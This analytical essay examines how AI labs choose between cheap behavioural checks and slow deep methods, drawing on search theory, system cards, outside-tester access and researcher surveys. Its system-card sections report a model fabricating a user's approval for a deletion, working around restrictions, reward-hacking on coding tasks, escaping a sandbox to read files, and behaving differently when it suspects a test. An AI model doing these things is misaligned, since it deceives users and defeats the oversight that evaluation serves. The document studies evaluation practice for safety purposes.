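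With fifteen independent cheap checks, the lab should hold when bad answers outnumber good ones by at least five, since each good answer cancels a bad one. Five checks alone save very little, because all five must return bad answers for the lab to hold.

On this measure the deep study beats ten independent cheap answers and loses to eleven, whereas in expected log-likelihood it lost to two. The logarithmic sum was calculated as if every answer were bad, and it included small shifts in belief that would never stop a release. The break-even of eleven depends on the invented error rates. A deep study that flagged only 40% of unsafe models and 2% of safe ones would have the same likelihood ratio but half the value.

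Overlap matters more here too. If ρ is above about 0.24, the ceiling of 1/ρ is below the 4.2 independent bad results the lab needs, and no number of cheap checks could justify a hold. Three of the four measured correlations are above that level. The formula describes the variance of an average, so this use of it is rough. Hossain and colleagues warn that an effective number of 3.5 does not mean that 3.5 judges could replace the full panel.

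Whether a test is useful also depends on the initial estimate of risk. Two physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, worked out the range of probabilities in which a doctor should order a test, as *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains. Without testing, the doctor should rule the disease out below that range and treat it above. For the imaginary lab, ignoring the cost of the test, one cheap check is useful only if the initial risk is between 6.9% and 14.3%. The range for the deep study is 0.6% to 35%, so neither is useful to a lab that puts the risk below 0.6%.

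### Weitzman's rule for the order of search

So far the lab has had to choose one option for the whole window. If it can try methods one after another, it also has to decide which to try first. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a general version of this problem. A searcher called Pandora faces several closed boxes, each with an uncertain prize and a known cost of opening. She can open any number of boxes in any order, and she keeps the best prize she finds.

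Weitzman gave each box a reservation value z, the number that solves

cost = E[max(prize − z, 0)]

where E means the average over possible prizes. If Pandora already held a prize worth z, she would be indifferent between stopping and opening the box. The best strategy is to open the box with the highest z first and carry on down the list, stopping when the best prize so far is worth more than the z of every box still closed.

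Take a box that pays R with probability p and otherwise nothing. The equation becomes cost = p(R − z), so z = R − cost/p. Compare two boxes:

risky box: costs 10, pays 100 with chance 0.2, so z = 100 − 10/0.2 = 50

safe box: costs 1, pays 12 with chance 0.9, so z = 12 − 1/0.9 ≈ 10.9

The average gains are almost equal, 10 for the risky box and 9.8 for the safe one, but Pandora should open the risky box first. If she finds 100, she can stop and save the cost of opening the safe box. If she opens the safe box first and finds 12, she will still want to open the risky one for a chance at 100. She gains 17.84 on average by starting with the risky box and 17.64 by starting with the safe one. The difference is small, but it goes against the intuition that a searcher should start with the safe option.

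Weitzman's own example has a larger gap between the boxes. A firm can research a process called alpha, which will certainly save money, or one called omega, which probably won't. Researching only alpha is worth 55.5 and researching only omega is worth 19.7, yet the firm should research omega first.

If the prize R is the same for every box, cost per answer is the right guide, because the box with the lowest cost/p has the highest z. The imaginary lab would then start with cheap checks, which take 2.2 days per answer, compared with 150 for the deep study. It should start with the deep study only if a deep answer is worth at least 148 more days of work to it than a cheap one.

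### Where a lab departs from Weitzman's assumptions

In Weitzman's model, boxes never expire. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that his rule can do arbitrarily badly when they do. In one instance of the paper's example, box 1 costs 0.99 to open and contains a prize of 100 with a 1% chance and 1 otherwise. Pandora can open it only in the first round. Box 2 costs very slightly less, contains 100 with a 1% chance and nothing otherwise, and stays available for another round. Weitzman's rule opens box 2 first because its z is 1.01, compared with 1 for box 1, and box 1 then expires. The average gain is 0.01, whereas opening box 1 and keeping its prize would have gained 1 on average.

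The imaginary lab's deep study is like box 1, because a 30-day study in a 30-day window has to start on the first day. If the lab runs a cheap check first, it has in effect decided against the study. A real lab can assign different people to each and run both at once, which Weitzman's model does not allow for.

If the lab has time for only one method, the order of search is irrelevant and the rule does not apply. In Weitzman's example, a firm that could research only one process should choose alpha, the safe one. He expected a binding time limit to favour less risky options generally, so a lab facing a deadline can reasonably prefer cheap checks.

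He also assumed that the boxes are independent, which overlapping tests are not. If one box holds clues about the others, Pandora has a reason to open it early apart from its prize. *Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2021) describes the resulting tension between finding a good box quickly and learning about the rest. In *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023), Pandora recalculates every z after each box she opens, and this version of the rule still has a guaranteed limit on how far it can fall short of a benchmark strategy.

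The assumption that fits a lab worst is that Pandora keeps only the best prize, because a lab keeps all its results and combines them. In *A More General Pandora Rule?*, Olszewski and Weber asked whether a similar rule could work when the payoff depends on everything the searcher finds. They proved that such a rule can be optimal in general only if the problem is equivalent to Weitzman's original. Their proof covers cases in which each extra prize adds no more than it would have added to a smaller collection. The lab's release rule does not meet that condition, since the first four bad results from cheap checks add no value and the fifth adds some.

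A lab's choice differs from Pandora's in two more ways. Pandora cannot take a prize from a closed box, but a lab can release a model it has not studied. In *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, Doval (2017) found that an option like this can change the order of search and when to stop. It makes skipping an expensive study more attractive. Weitzman also noted that a cheap project might be worth doing first if it yields some benefit while the search continues. Cheap checks often do, because staff can use the results to fix a model that is still in training.

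### When preferring cheap checks is rational

A lab is right to rely on cheap checks for faults that would show up often. Kaur calculates how well a clean result on a 520-prompt benchmark separates a model with a given rate of harmful answers from one with half that rate. If the higher rate is 1%, a clean result is strong evidence, because it divides the odds that the model is the worse one by about 14. If the higher rate is 0.1%, it divides them by only 1.3, and at 0.01% the lab would need almost 14,000 prompts to halve the odds. Kaur's calculation assumes independent prompts, so a benchmark full of paraphrases would need more prompts to give the same evidence.

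Cheap checks are also the better choice if they fail in different ways, as the fifteen independent checks showed. They would lose that advantage if the deep study's chance of producing an answer rose from 20% to about 32%. A lab that initially estimates the risk at below 0.6% can justifiably skip the deep study if it has good grounds for the estimate.

The preference becomes a mistake when the lab counts test results without considering how much each one adds. Fifteen clean results from tests that share a weakness give hardly more reason for confidence than one. *nostalgebraist's shortform* describes another way test results can lose their value as evidence: if a lab runs the same tests on snapshot after snapshot and adjusts training until the model passes, any model it releases will pass, so a pass no longer shows much about whether the model is safe.

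In such cases, a method that fails differently can deserve priority even if it fails more often. Dung and Mai (2025) make this argument about techniques for building safe models in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all ten would fail at once in one of every ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if their failures always coincided. A deep study has this advantage over cheap checks only if it can catch the problems they miss, and a lab would have to establish that for each method.

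The arithmetic also quantifies the cost and performance explanations. If cost is the obstacle, cutting the imaginary study from 30 days to 2, with the same 20% chance of an answer, would let the lab make fifteen attempts in its window. If those attempts were independent, the lab would have a 96% chance of at least one strong answer. If performance is the obstacle, the likelihood ratio may be closer to 3 than to 20. A bad result would then raise the estimated risk from 2% to only 5.8%, and the lab would be right to skip the study even if someone else did it for free.

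## What labs disclose about their methods and testing time

The imaginary lab knew how many days it had and how often each method would give an answer. Real labs publish few such figures, but their system cards list the tests they ran, and outside testers often report what access they had. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, describes a wide range of methods used on one model.

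### The mix of methods on one model

Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. The alignment part of the card draws on fixed tests, the automated behavioural audit, white-box analysis, a review of training, monitoring of the model's use by staff, and reports from outside testers. It also covers abilities that a misaligned model would need, such as completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Apart from the white-box analysis and the checks on training tasks, all of these assessments are based on what the model writes or does.

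The card describes the effort in nearly the same words as the Opus 5 card from less than six weeks earlier, including the phrase "many person-days of expert time", so a reader can't tell whether the effort is growing. The size of the audit explains why a model does most of the reading. At ten minutes per session, a person would need 85 working days to read all 4,100 sessions, and one session can contain dozens of conversations.

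Claude Mythos 5 did that reading, scored the audit transcripts, and shared the investigator's role with a helpful-only version of itself. A blind spot in Mythos 5 could therefore affect every score, as with the imaginary lab's fifteen checks. Anthropic tests for one possible flaw of this kind by checking whether its models grade a transcript more leniently when told that Claude wrote it. Mythos 5.1 did so slightly, the first model to do so since Opus 4.7. This doesn't affect Mythos 5.1's own audit, which Mythos 5 judged, but it would matter if Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 to judge later models.

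Monitoring staff use avoids a weakness of the audit because the situations are real. In fewer than 0.01% of completions, the monitoring system detected the model working around a restriction to finish a task. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation in which the user gave it. The system found no case of the model deliberately underperforming on a test or deceiving people over a long period.

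Anthropic also ran classifiers over the model's training episodes. On a large family of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 cheated and was rewarded for it in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts to cheat were far more common. On tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent of those models, the classifier flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of each model's episodes, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate.

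A test of a new model can also end up mostly testing an older one. Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on, and these send some requests to an older model. In a Gray Swan test of prompt injection in coding, 9.26% of the attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, but the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave 95% of the valid responses. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. The 9.26% is a fair measure of the product as people use it, but it provides little information about the new model.

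The same substitution affected a smaller version of the audit, which Anthropic used to compare the model with and without its safeguards. This version had about 720 scenarios and no real tools. With safeguards, the model scored as slightly less aligned, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

### Counting pages

The card's contents page gives a rough idea of the balance between behavioural and white-box work. The alignment assessment runs from page 90 to page 138. Counting from the start of each part to the start of the next gives these lengths:

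| Part of the alignment assessment | First page | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction and main findings | 90 | 4 |
| Staff use and an incident in outside testing | 94 | 3 |
| Review of training | 97 | 7 |
| Automated behavioural audit | 104 | 18 |
| Honesty and hallucinations | 122 | 5 |
| White-box analysis | 127 | 4 |
| Possible underperformance on dangerous-capability tests | 131 | under 1 |
| Abilities useful for evading safeguards | 131 | 8 |

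The audit gets four and a half times as many pages as the white-box analysis, but page counts don't show how much effort each took. The audit produces dozens of scores, and the card defines and charts each one. It covers 47 of them, from fraud to self-preservation, before those on the model's character. The white-box analysis has fewer findings, and one that took a week of work may fill only a paragraph.

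Card length also varies for reasons unrelated to testing. The June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had 319 pages, according to *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), while the last entry in the September card's contents is on page 210. This difference doesn't imply that Anthropic cut its testing by a third. The September card also has 27 pages on the model's welfare, more than on the audit and the white-box analysis combined.

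Page counts have a more serious flaw as evidence of how much effort labs lose when a method fails, because they can leave out the failures. If researchers spend two months on an interpretability project that fails, the card may not mention it, whereas an inconclusive behavioural test still produces a score to report. We'd therefore expect a small white-box section both from a lab that rarely tries deep methods and from one that often tries them and fails.

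White-box work has since become harder to separate from the audit. In the card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews transcripts from the behavioural audit. A judge then scores from 1 to 10 how far the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that the tools connected this awareness to a specific choice the model made. As cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports, the share of transcripts with such a score has risen with each of the last four models:

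| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more for evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Like Google's probes, this is a quick, repeatable form of white-box analysis. Labs are evidently willing to look inside a model with such methods, so a general reluctance to do white-box work is unlikely to explain its small share of the card.

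If awareness of being tested influenced a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, the audit's averages may not describe what the model does in ordinary use. cheema reasonably complains that the card's wording leaves the true prevalence unclear and that Anthropic barely estimates the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. We can't tell from the percentage alone whether the model behaved better because it suspected a test, which would make the audit too reassuring, or played along with an obviously artificial scenario, which could make it too alarming.

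### How results reach the release decision

Test results feed into a longer argument about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, breaks the case on misalignment into eight claims. One is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely, meaning serious misalignment that runs through much of a model's behaviour and that nobody has noticed. Four supporting claims underlie it:

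1. Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
2. Experience with training processes that were deliberately designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
3. The particular training processes used for these models were somewhat unlikely to produce it.
4. The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

Only the fourth claim rests on the models' alignment assessment, and white-box analysis is one part of that assessment. Other claims in the report concern whether a model could hide strong abilities and whether monitoring would limit the harm if it misbehaved. A lab that reasons this way can make its case without any one white-box study, so it has less reason to delay a launch for one. For the same reason, a single clean interpretability result wouldn't let the lab drop much of its other evidence.

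In the cards it publishes between risk reports, Anthropic relies largely on comparisons with other models. The Opus 5 card starts from the premise that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5. Anthropic had already judged Fable 5's alignment risk to be very low, and it found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. In the June card, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in tests of its behaviour. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 was better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but worse than recent Opus and Mythos models. Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5.

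A deep study of Mythos 5.1 could support an argument like this only if someone had done the same study on Opus 5. A lab would therefore have reason to prefer repeatable checks even if its deep studies never failed.

However, if Anthropic was wrong about the first model in the chain of comparisons, the mistake carries over to every later model it found to be "about the same". Something close to this happened in 2026. By the September card, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", even though Mythos 5.1 had done better than Mythos 5 on the audit. It raised the estimate because it was less certain after outside evaluators caught incidents in cybersecurity evaluations that its internal tests had missed.

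When a decision depends on a threshold, it can be hard to follow how a lab got from its results to the decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the blog thezvi, says of Anthropic's risk categories: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." His example is a biology exercise on Mythos 5.2 in which participants had 16 hours for a task. Of the 16 who worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how new its ideas were.

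Anthropic concluded that the model was still below its second biology threshold, which concerns new weapons. Mowshowitz agrees and thinks most such decisions have been good, but he wants to know what higher number would have changed the answer. That is a fair question to ask of any method, because a lab that hasn't decided in advance what would stop a release can't say which tests could stop it, or therefore which are worth waiting for.

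### What the card leaves out

To check its own disclosure, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to many internal discussion channels and asked it to compare them with a near-final draft of the alignment assessment. Mythos 5 called the draft accurate and "unusually candid" but listed some omissions. The draft reported two further observations from outside testing only in aggregate, and its list of the audit's blind spots left out some that staff had identified, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but the exercise has some value because the model named omissions and Anthropic published them.

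Anthropic replied that it could not freely describe the two observations without third-party approval, and that it considered neither as concerning as the incident it did report. In that incident, which happened in one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 used a flaw in a tester's setup to read files outside its sandbox, the isolated computer it was supposed to stay in.

Anthropic's reply about rare behaviours matters more here. It said that no feasible number of investigations could characterise them well, and called this "an inherent limitation of behavioral evaluations, rather than a temporary blind spot". A quick calculation supports this. If a model did something dangerous in one session out of 10,000, an audit of 4,100 sessions would miss it about two times in three. Anthropic would need about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and would still have only a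 handful of examples to study. This limitation is the card's best argument for some method other than sampling behaviour, though it doesn't establish that interpretability or proof could characterise rare behaviours any better.

Other gaps in testing are easier to fix. The 1 September card reports limited coverage of very long tasks, of several models working together, of languages other than English, and of tasks that a model can't complete without breaking the rules. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that the company had broadened its testing to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. A lab that finds a gap in a behavioural audit can write new scenarios and run them on the next model. Cheap checks therefore improve with each release, an advantage over a method that needs a year of research before its next version.

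Fast testing also lets errors through. In the September card, Gray Swan corrected its earlier results for Claude 5 models. Because a default setting had changed, the models had been able to reason before answering in runs labelled "without thinking". The scores looked ordinary, so a reader could not have known from them that the label was wrong.

Different behavioural tests can also give different impressions of the same model. The Opus 5.5 announcement describes the audit as "the most comprehensive alignment test we run" and reports that the model got the best scores to date. The system card adds that Opus 5.5, when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Both results can be true, since the audit averages over thousands of scenarios and the other test looks at one kind of misuse.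 But someone who read only the announcement would see only the more favourable result.

### Staff surveys and the question of AI research

One risk Anthropic tracks is that its models could take over AI research and speed it up faster than people can keep it safe. This is hard to test directly because it involves the ability to do weeks of open-ended work. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a quick and inexpensive check, a survey of how its staff used the model.

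METR reviewed that part of the report, in which Anthropic had argued that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR thought the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that AI could speed research up substantially, and so add to the danger, well before it could do all of it.

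METR accepted the conclusion because its own evaluations and the absence of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field suggested that the model couldn't do this work. Without that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. It also recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, along with other sources of evidence that would give earlier warning.

So the survey did influence the decision, and a harder test might have provided better evidence. The review doesn't show that Anthropic had a harder test in mind and rejected it because it might fail. Under the worked model, a better test would have had little value in February, since it would probably have confirmed a decision that was already correct. It would become more valuable as the AI models approached the threshold.

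By September, Anthropic had more evidence. The Fable 5.1 card has sections on a test called CoBench, broader measures of how much AI is accelerating the company's research, the trend in the models' general capability, and METR's outside testing. It also lists ways the model fell short of human researchers. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

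METR then made a slower and much more intrusive assessment, using far more internal information than its pre-release tests had. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That range includes the doubling Anthropic had said it did not see. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger the relevant threshold, and Mowshowitz objected strongly.

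This sequence is a small test of the report's argument. A survey easily produced a number that meant little, and slower work produced an estimate close enough to the decision threshold for people to disagree about the decision. The slower work was not a deep method as defined here, because METR was estimating the pace of research rather than looking for causes inside the model. But it produced an answer, which counts against assuming that slow inquiry usually fails to produce one.

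### How long outside testers get

Testers complained to Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. Readers can check this for one group using METR's published summaries.

METR works mostly through an API, which lets outsiders send text to a model and receive its replies. It had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days, with the model's reasoning visible (METR, 2026), and to Opus 5.5 for another 10 business days (METR, 2026). Each period lasted two weeks, a quarter as long as the laboratory trial with novices.

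For Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) used a deliberately small set of tasks that it hoped would give a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not establish the limit without first developing more hard tasks. In this report's terms, this was an inconclusive attempt with a quick method, and METR said so. It then drew on background trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic to judge that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

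By contrast, OpenAI let METR (2026) use both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, also in June, and a version described as "railfree", and read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied updated answers to a risk questionnaire. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) dates its observations to 23 September, although Anthropic did not release the model until 9 November.

| Model | Launch or summary date | Access for METR | Main evidence METR describes |
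|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | API | 38 hard software tasks and an open-ended research task |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | API to two versions, raw reasoning | A suite of software tasks and questionnaire answers |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | API for 10 business days, visible reasoning | Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | API for 10 business days | Capability testing on five tasks |
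| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | API | A research task, a questionnaire and an interview |

The last column shows how much an outside test can depend on the company. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic and on background trends, and added a small number of its own tests. Anthropic's card reports that METR's external testing produced findings consistent with Anthropic's own assessment. That is accurate, but the agreement means less because much of METR's evidence came from Anthropic.

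Outside tests don't always address the question the lab is answering. METR wrote that its work on Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and did not assess the model's alignment. In the model's card, Anthropic still cites external testing as consistent with its determination on AI research. Readers can easily mistake "tested by METR" for a broader endorsement than METR gave.

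The labs can also influence what METR publishes. METR summarized its work on Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 under unpaid agreements, and Anthropic could review and edit the summaries before METR signed off on the final text. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post because METR had received sensitive information. The approval process may not have changed anything of substance, but an outside tester working under such terms needs the company's permission to report an inconclusive result.

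API access restricts the choice of methods more than the two weeks do. Testers who can only send text and read replies cannot do white-box analysis, which requires access to a model's activations or weights, however much time they have. Their reliance on behavioural tests is therefore poor evidence that labs prefer these tests because they cost less or are more likely to succeed. It reflects the access labs are willing to give, which they limit partly for security.

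### What the dates reveal about deadlines

Launch dates roughly indicate the pressure inside a lab. Anthropic released models on 9 June, 24 July, 1 September, 22 September and 9 November, at intervals of 45, 39, 21 and 48 days. An eight-week study would have taken longer than any of these intervals, so the company would have been selling a newer model by the time the results came in. Anthropic described this problem with its wet-lab trial.

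The pace is even harder on outside testers. METR produced assessments of three models in just over three weeks. It published its summaries of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and dated its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September.

But a lab can train and test several models at once, so the release window for one model can be longer than the interval between launches. Forty-seven days before Mythos 5.2 launched, METR had already formed its view of the model, so at least one testable version existed for that long. That is longer than the imaginary lab's 30 days, and a month-long study started in September could have fitted into the window.

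However, METR tested an early snapshot, and further training could have changed the model after METR had finished. A lab can give outsiders a long look at an early version or a short look at the final one, and each choice weakens the evidence in a different way. Quick checks mostly avoid this problem because a lab can run them on both versions. A deep study of the early snapshot would need some reason to think its findings still held in November, and behavioural tests on both versions might be the easiest way to provide one.

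Tests for misalignment may need to finish before a lab starts using a model internally, which happens before launch. Anthropic argues that known or context-dependent misalignment is more likely to cause catastrophic harm through use inside the company than through external use, so it reviews models before internal use as well as before launch. A month-long study that begins only when a launch candidate is ready would come too late to inform the decision about internal use, even if the lab could delay the launch.

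## What practitioners report and what researchers publish

A system card lists the tests a lab ran, but it seldom explains why staff chose those tests over others. Surveys and interviews are better evidence of researchers' reasons, and counts of published papers roughly show what work they finish. But very few of the people surveyed work at a frontier lab, so most of this evidence describes the wider field.

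### Barriers to research with people

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17 of them. The questions were about research with human participants, which is often slow and expensive but isn't a deep method, so the answers are evidence about how researchers treat expense, not depth. Most participants came through a single conference, held by the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI. Sixty-six worked or studied at universities, and only seven worked in industry.

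Bo and colleagues asked participants to rate how often they did various kinds of human research, from "never" to "always", and how far they would include each kind in their work, from "definitely not" to "definitely". For the second rating, they prompted participants to consider how useful the research would be. They put both ratings on a scale from 0 to 4 and took the difference. In every discipline and for every kind of study, participants valued the research more than they practised it.

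The size of that gap is hard to interpret because the scales measure different things. Someone who would "definitely" use field studies and runs one in about half of their projects gets a gap of roughly 2, even if none of the other projects need one.

The ratings of barriers are more informative. Participants rated how severely each of a dozen factors had affected their own ability to do human research, with 4 as the most severe. Lack of time had the highest average rating, 2.6, followed by lack of funding (2.3), access to participants (1.8) and lack of collaborators (1.7). Doubts about whether human studies are useful or robust averaged only 1.2, and worries about careers 0.9. Researchers who described their work as technical gave similar ratings, with 2.7 for time and 1.1 for doubts about usefulness.

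This is weaker evidence than it looks that time and resources matter more than performance, because the question favours that answer. Bo and colleagues asked what had held people back from human research, and someone who sees no value in such research has not been held back from it. They acknowledge that they probably reached too few sceptics. "Lack of time" can also hide a judgement about value, since people find time for the work they consider most important.

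Another part of the survey avoids some of these problems by asking about the field in general. Participants read about four risks and rated how useful several methods, some of which involve people, would be against each. For serious harms that are already happening, researchers from fields such as psychology and social science rated the methods involving people 0.74 points higher on average than the others. This preference was 0.32 points weaker among technical researchers and 0.33 points weaker for future harms.

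Together, these estimates imply that technical researchers saw almost no advantage (0.09 points) in human methods for the human extinction scenario, where mechanistic interpretability was one of the alternatives. So the people whose training is closest to that of a lab's safety staff do doubt the value of human methods, at least for the risk that most concerns the labs' critics, and the barrier ratings barely reflect those doubts.

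In the interviews, an industry researcher said that companies update some models too often to evaluate every version with human participants. Anthropic had the same problem with its wet-lab trial.

### How companies test their products

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry at the time. Those in industry said that their companies needed safety evaluations to make consequential decisions, but relied on red-teaming, usage logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. One participant thought companies often developed and publicised safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign.

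Part of the problem is that benchmarks need upkeep. The participants knew that published questions leak into training data and that benchmarks saturate, yet only one regularly updated his benchmark, giving each dataset an estimated expiry date. Another had planned to maintain his but lost the incentive because he couldn't find out whether anyone used it. Labs can run benchmarks cheaply partly because someone else paid to build them, but there is often no funding to keep them useful.

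These companies had moved from one kind of behavioural test to others. The participants did not mention interpretability, but this means little because the interviews were about benchmarks. Their own benchmarks covered topics such as mental health, bias and toxicity, and Li and colleagues do not name the participants' employers, so the accounts may not describe how a frontier lab tests for catastrophic risks.

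Smaller companies often lack even good cheap checks. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 companies that sell AI products, all connected to one startup accelerator. Seven had no explicit criteria for evaluating their product, and only three had structured test sets with automated scoring. At 19 companies, developers tested the product as a side task. Seventeen of the 27 reported low confidence that a new version of their product was better than the last, and another two reported none.

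When Lu and colleagues asked the companies what they needed, automated evaluation was the strongest theme. These firms change their products often and can't tell whether the changes help, so they want quick, repeatable tests. Frontier labs need repeatable checks for much the same reason. However, only four of the 27 companies named safety or compliance as a main technical challenge, so the survey is mostly about product quality.

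### What experts would fund

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, came closer to the choice between cheap and deep methods. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 experts rated areas of technical safety and security research from a list of 105, mostly in their own specialities. They gave two ratings from 1 to 5:

- **Importance:** whether solving an area's core problems, and putting the solutions into practice, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage).
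- **Tractability:** whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues ranked the 76 areas that had enough ratings by multiplying the two averages. The table shows some of the areas most relevant to the choice between cheap checks and deep methods, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank of 76 |
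|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 2 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 3 |
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of language models' reasoning | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 12 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 13 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 4.14 (14) | 4.20 (15) | 14 |
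| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 54 |
| Interpretability foundations | 3.38 (8) | 3.43 (7) | 55 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 60 |

Experts rated importance on the assumption that a method would succeed. An expert who thought formal verification would probably fail, but would make AI much safer if it worked, should therefore have rated it low on tractability and high on importance. Instead, formal verification scored below the evaluations on both, and so did feature and circuit analysis, which traces how parts of a network produce its behaviour. The experts apparently doubted how much safety these methods would bring even if they worked, which supports the performance explanation.

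They were much more positive about interpretability work that tests whether the field's methods are valid and puts them to use, and this was among the areas on which they agreed most closely. They disagreed sharply about feature and circuit analysis. The seven ratings of its importance averaged 3.43 but ranged from 1 to 5, so some thought the work could matter a great deal while others thought it would hardly matter at all.

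The experts who rated research into how language models reason all gave it the top score for importance, but they were less sure that $10 million would achieve much. Eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it has learned even when its answers don't reflect it, scored 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues think such areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years, and they acknowledge that a two-year limit puts long projects at a disadvantage. The gap between the two ratings was widest for access control, which is security engineering, so experts also expect slow progress on some important work outside deep methods.

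The exact ranks deserve little weight because only about one in ten of the 515 people invited took part, and some areas had just three raters. If one of the three experts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations had scored their importance one point lower, the area would have dropped from second place to fifth. The difference between evaluations as a group and formal verification is more reliable, because it appears across several areas and eleven people rated formal verification.

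O'Brien and colleagues mention that popular research could crowd out less visible work, but they did not measure whether it does. They concluded that evaluations of dangerous capabilities were still underfunded relative to their importance. An expert can believe this and also want more interpretability work, but in early 2025 this group did not think cheap checks were getting more than their share of funding.

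### What the labs publish

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into nine approaches and judged what each approach offers a company. The papers appeared between January 2022 and July 2024, so the count is out of date. The table covers the four most common approaches and safety by design, which includes attempts to build AI systems with formal proofs of how they will behave.

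| Approach | Papers | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Fewer offensive replies | Fewer prohibited outputs | Much more helpful models |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Little effect on customers, but helps hiring | Could help meet rules on explaining decisions, or hasten them | Indirect, through better understanding |
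| Robustness | 10 | Fewer embarrassing failures | Needed where rules demand high reliability | Opens up higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Supports claims of safety | Meets testing requirements | Some lessons for improving models |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little public attention | Hard to mandate before it works | Unlikely in the near future |

The remaining nine papers covered power-seeking, honesty, unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) and model organisms (models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them). Two other approaches, multi-agent safety and the control of untrusted models, had no papers.

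Labs published about twice as many papers on mechanistic interpretability as on safety evaluations, whereas evaluations outweigh interpretability in Anthropic's system card. These publications suggest that labs don't avoid deep work whenever it might fail. But most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the company's values and history more than any commercial incentive.

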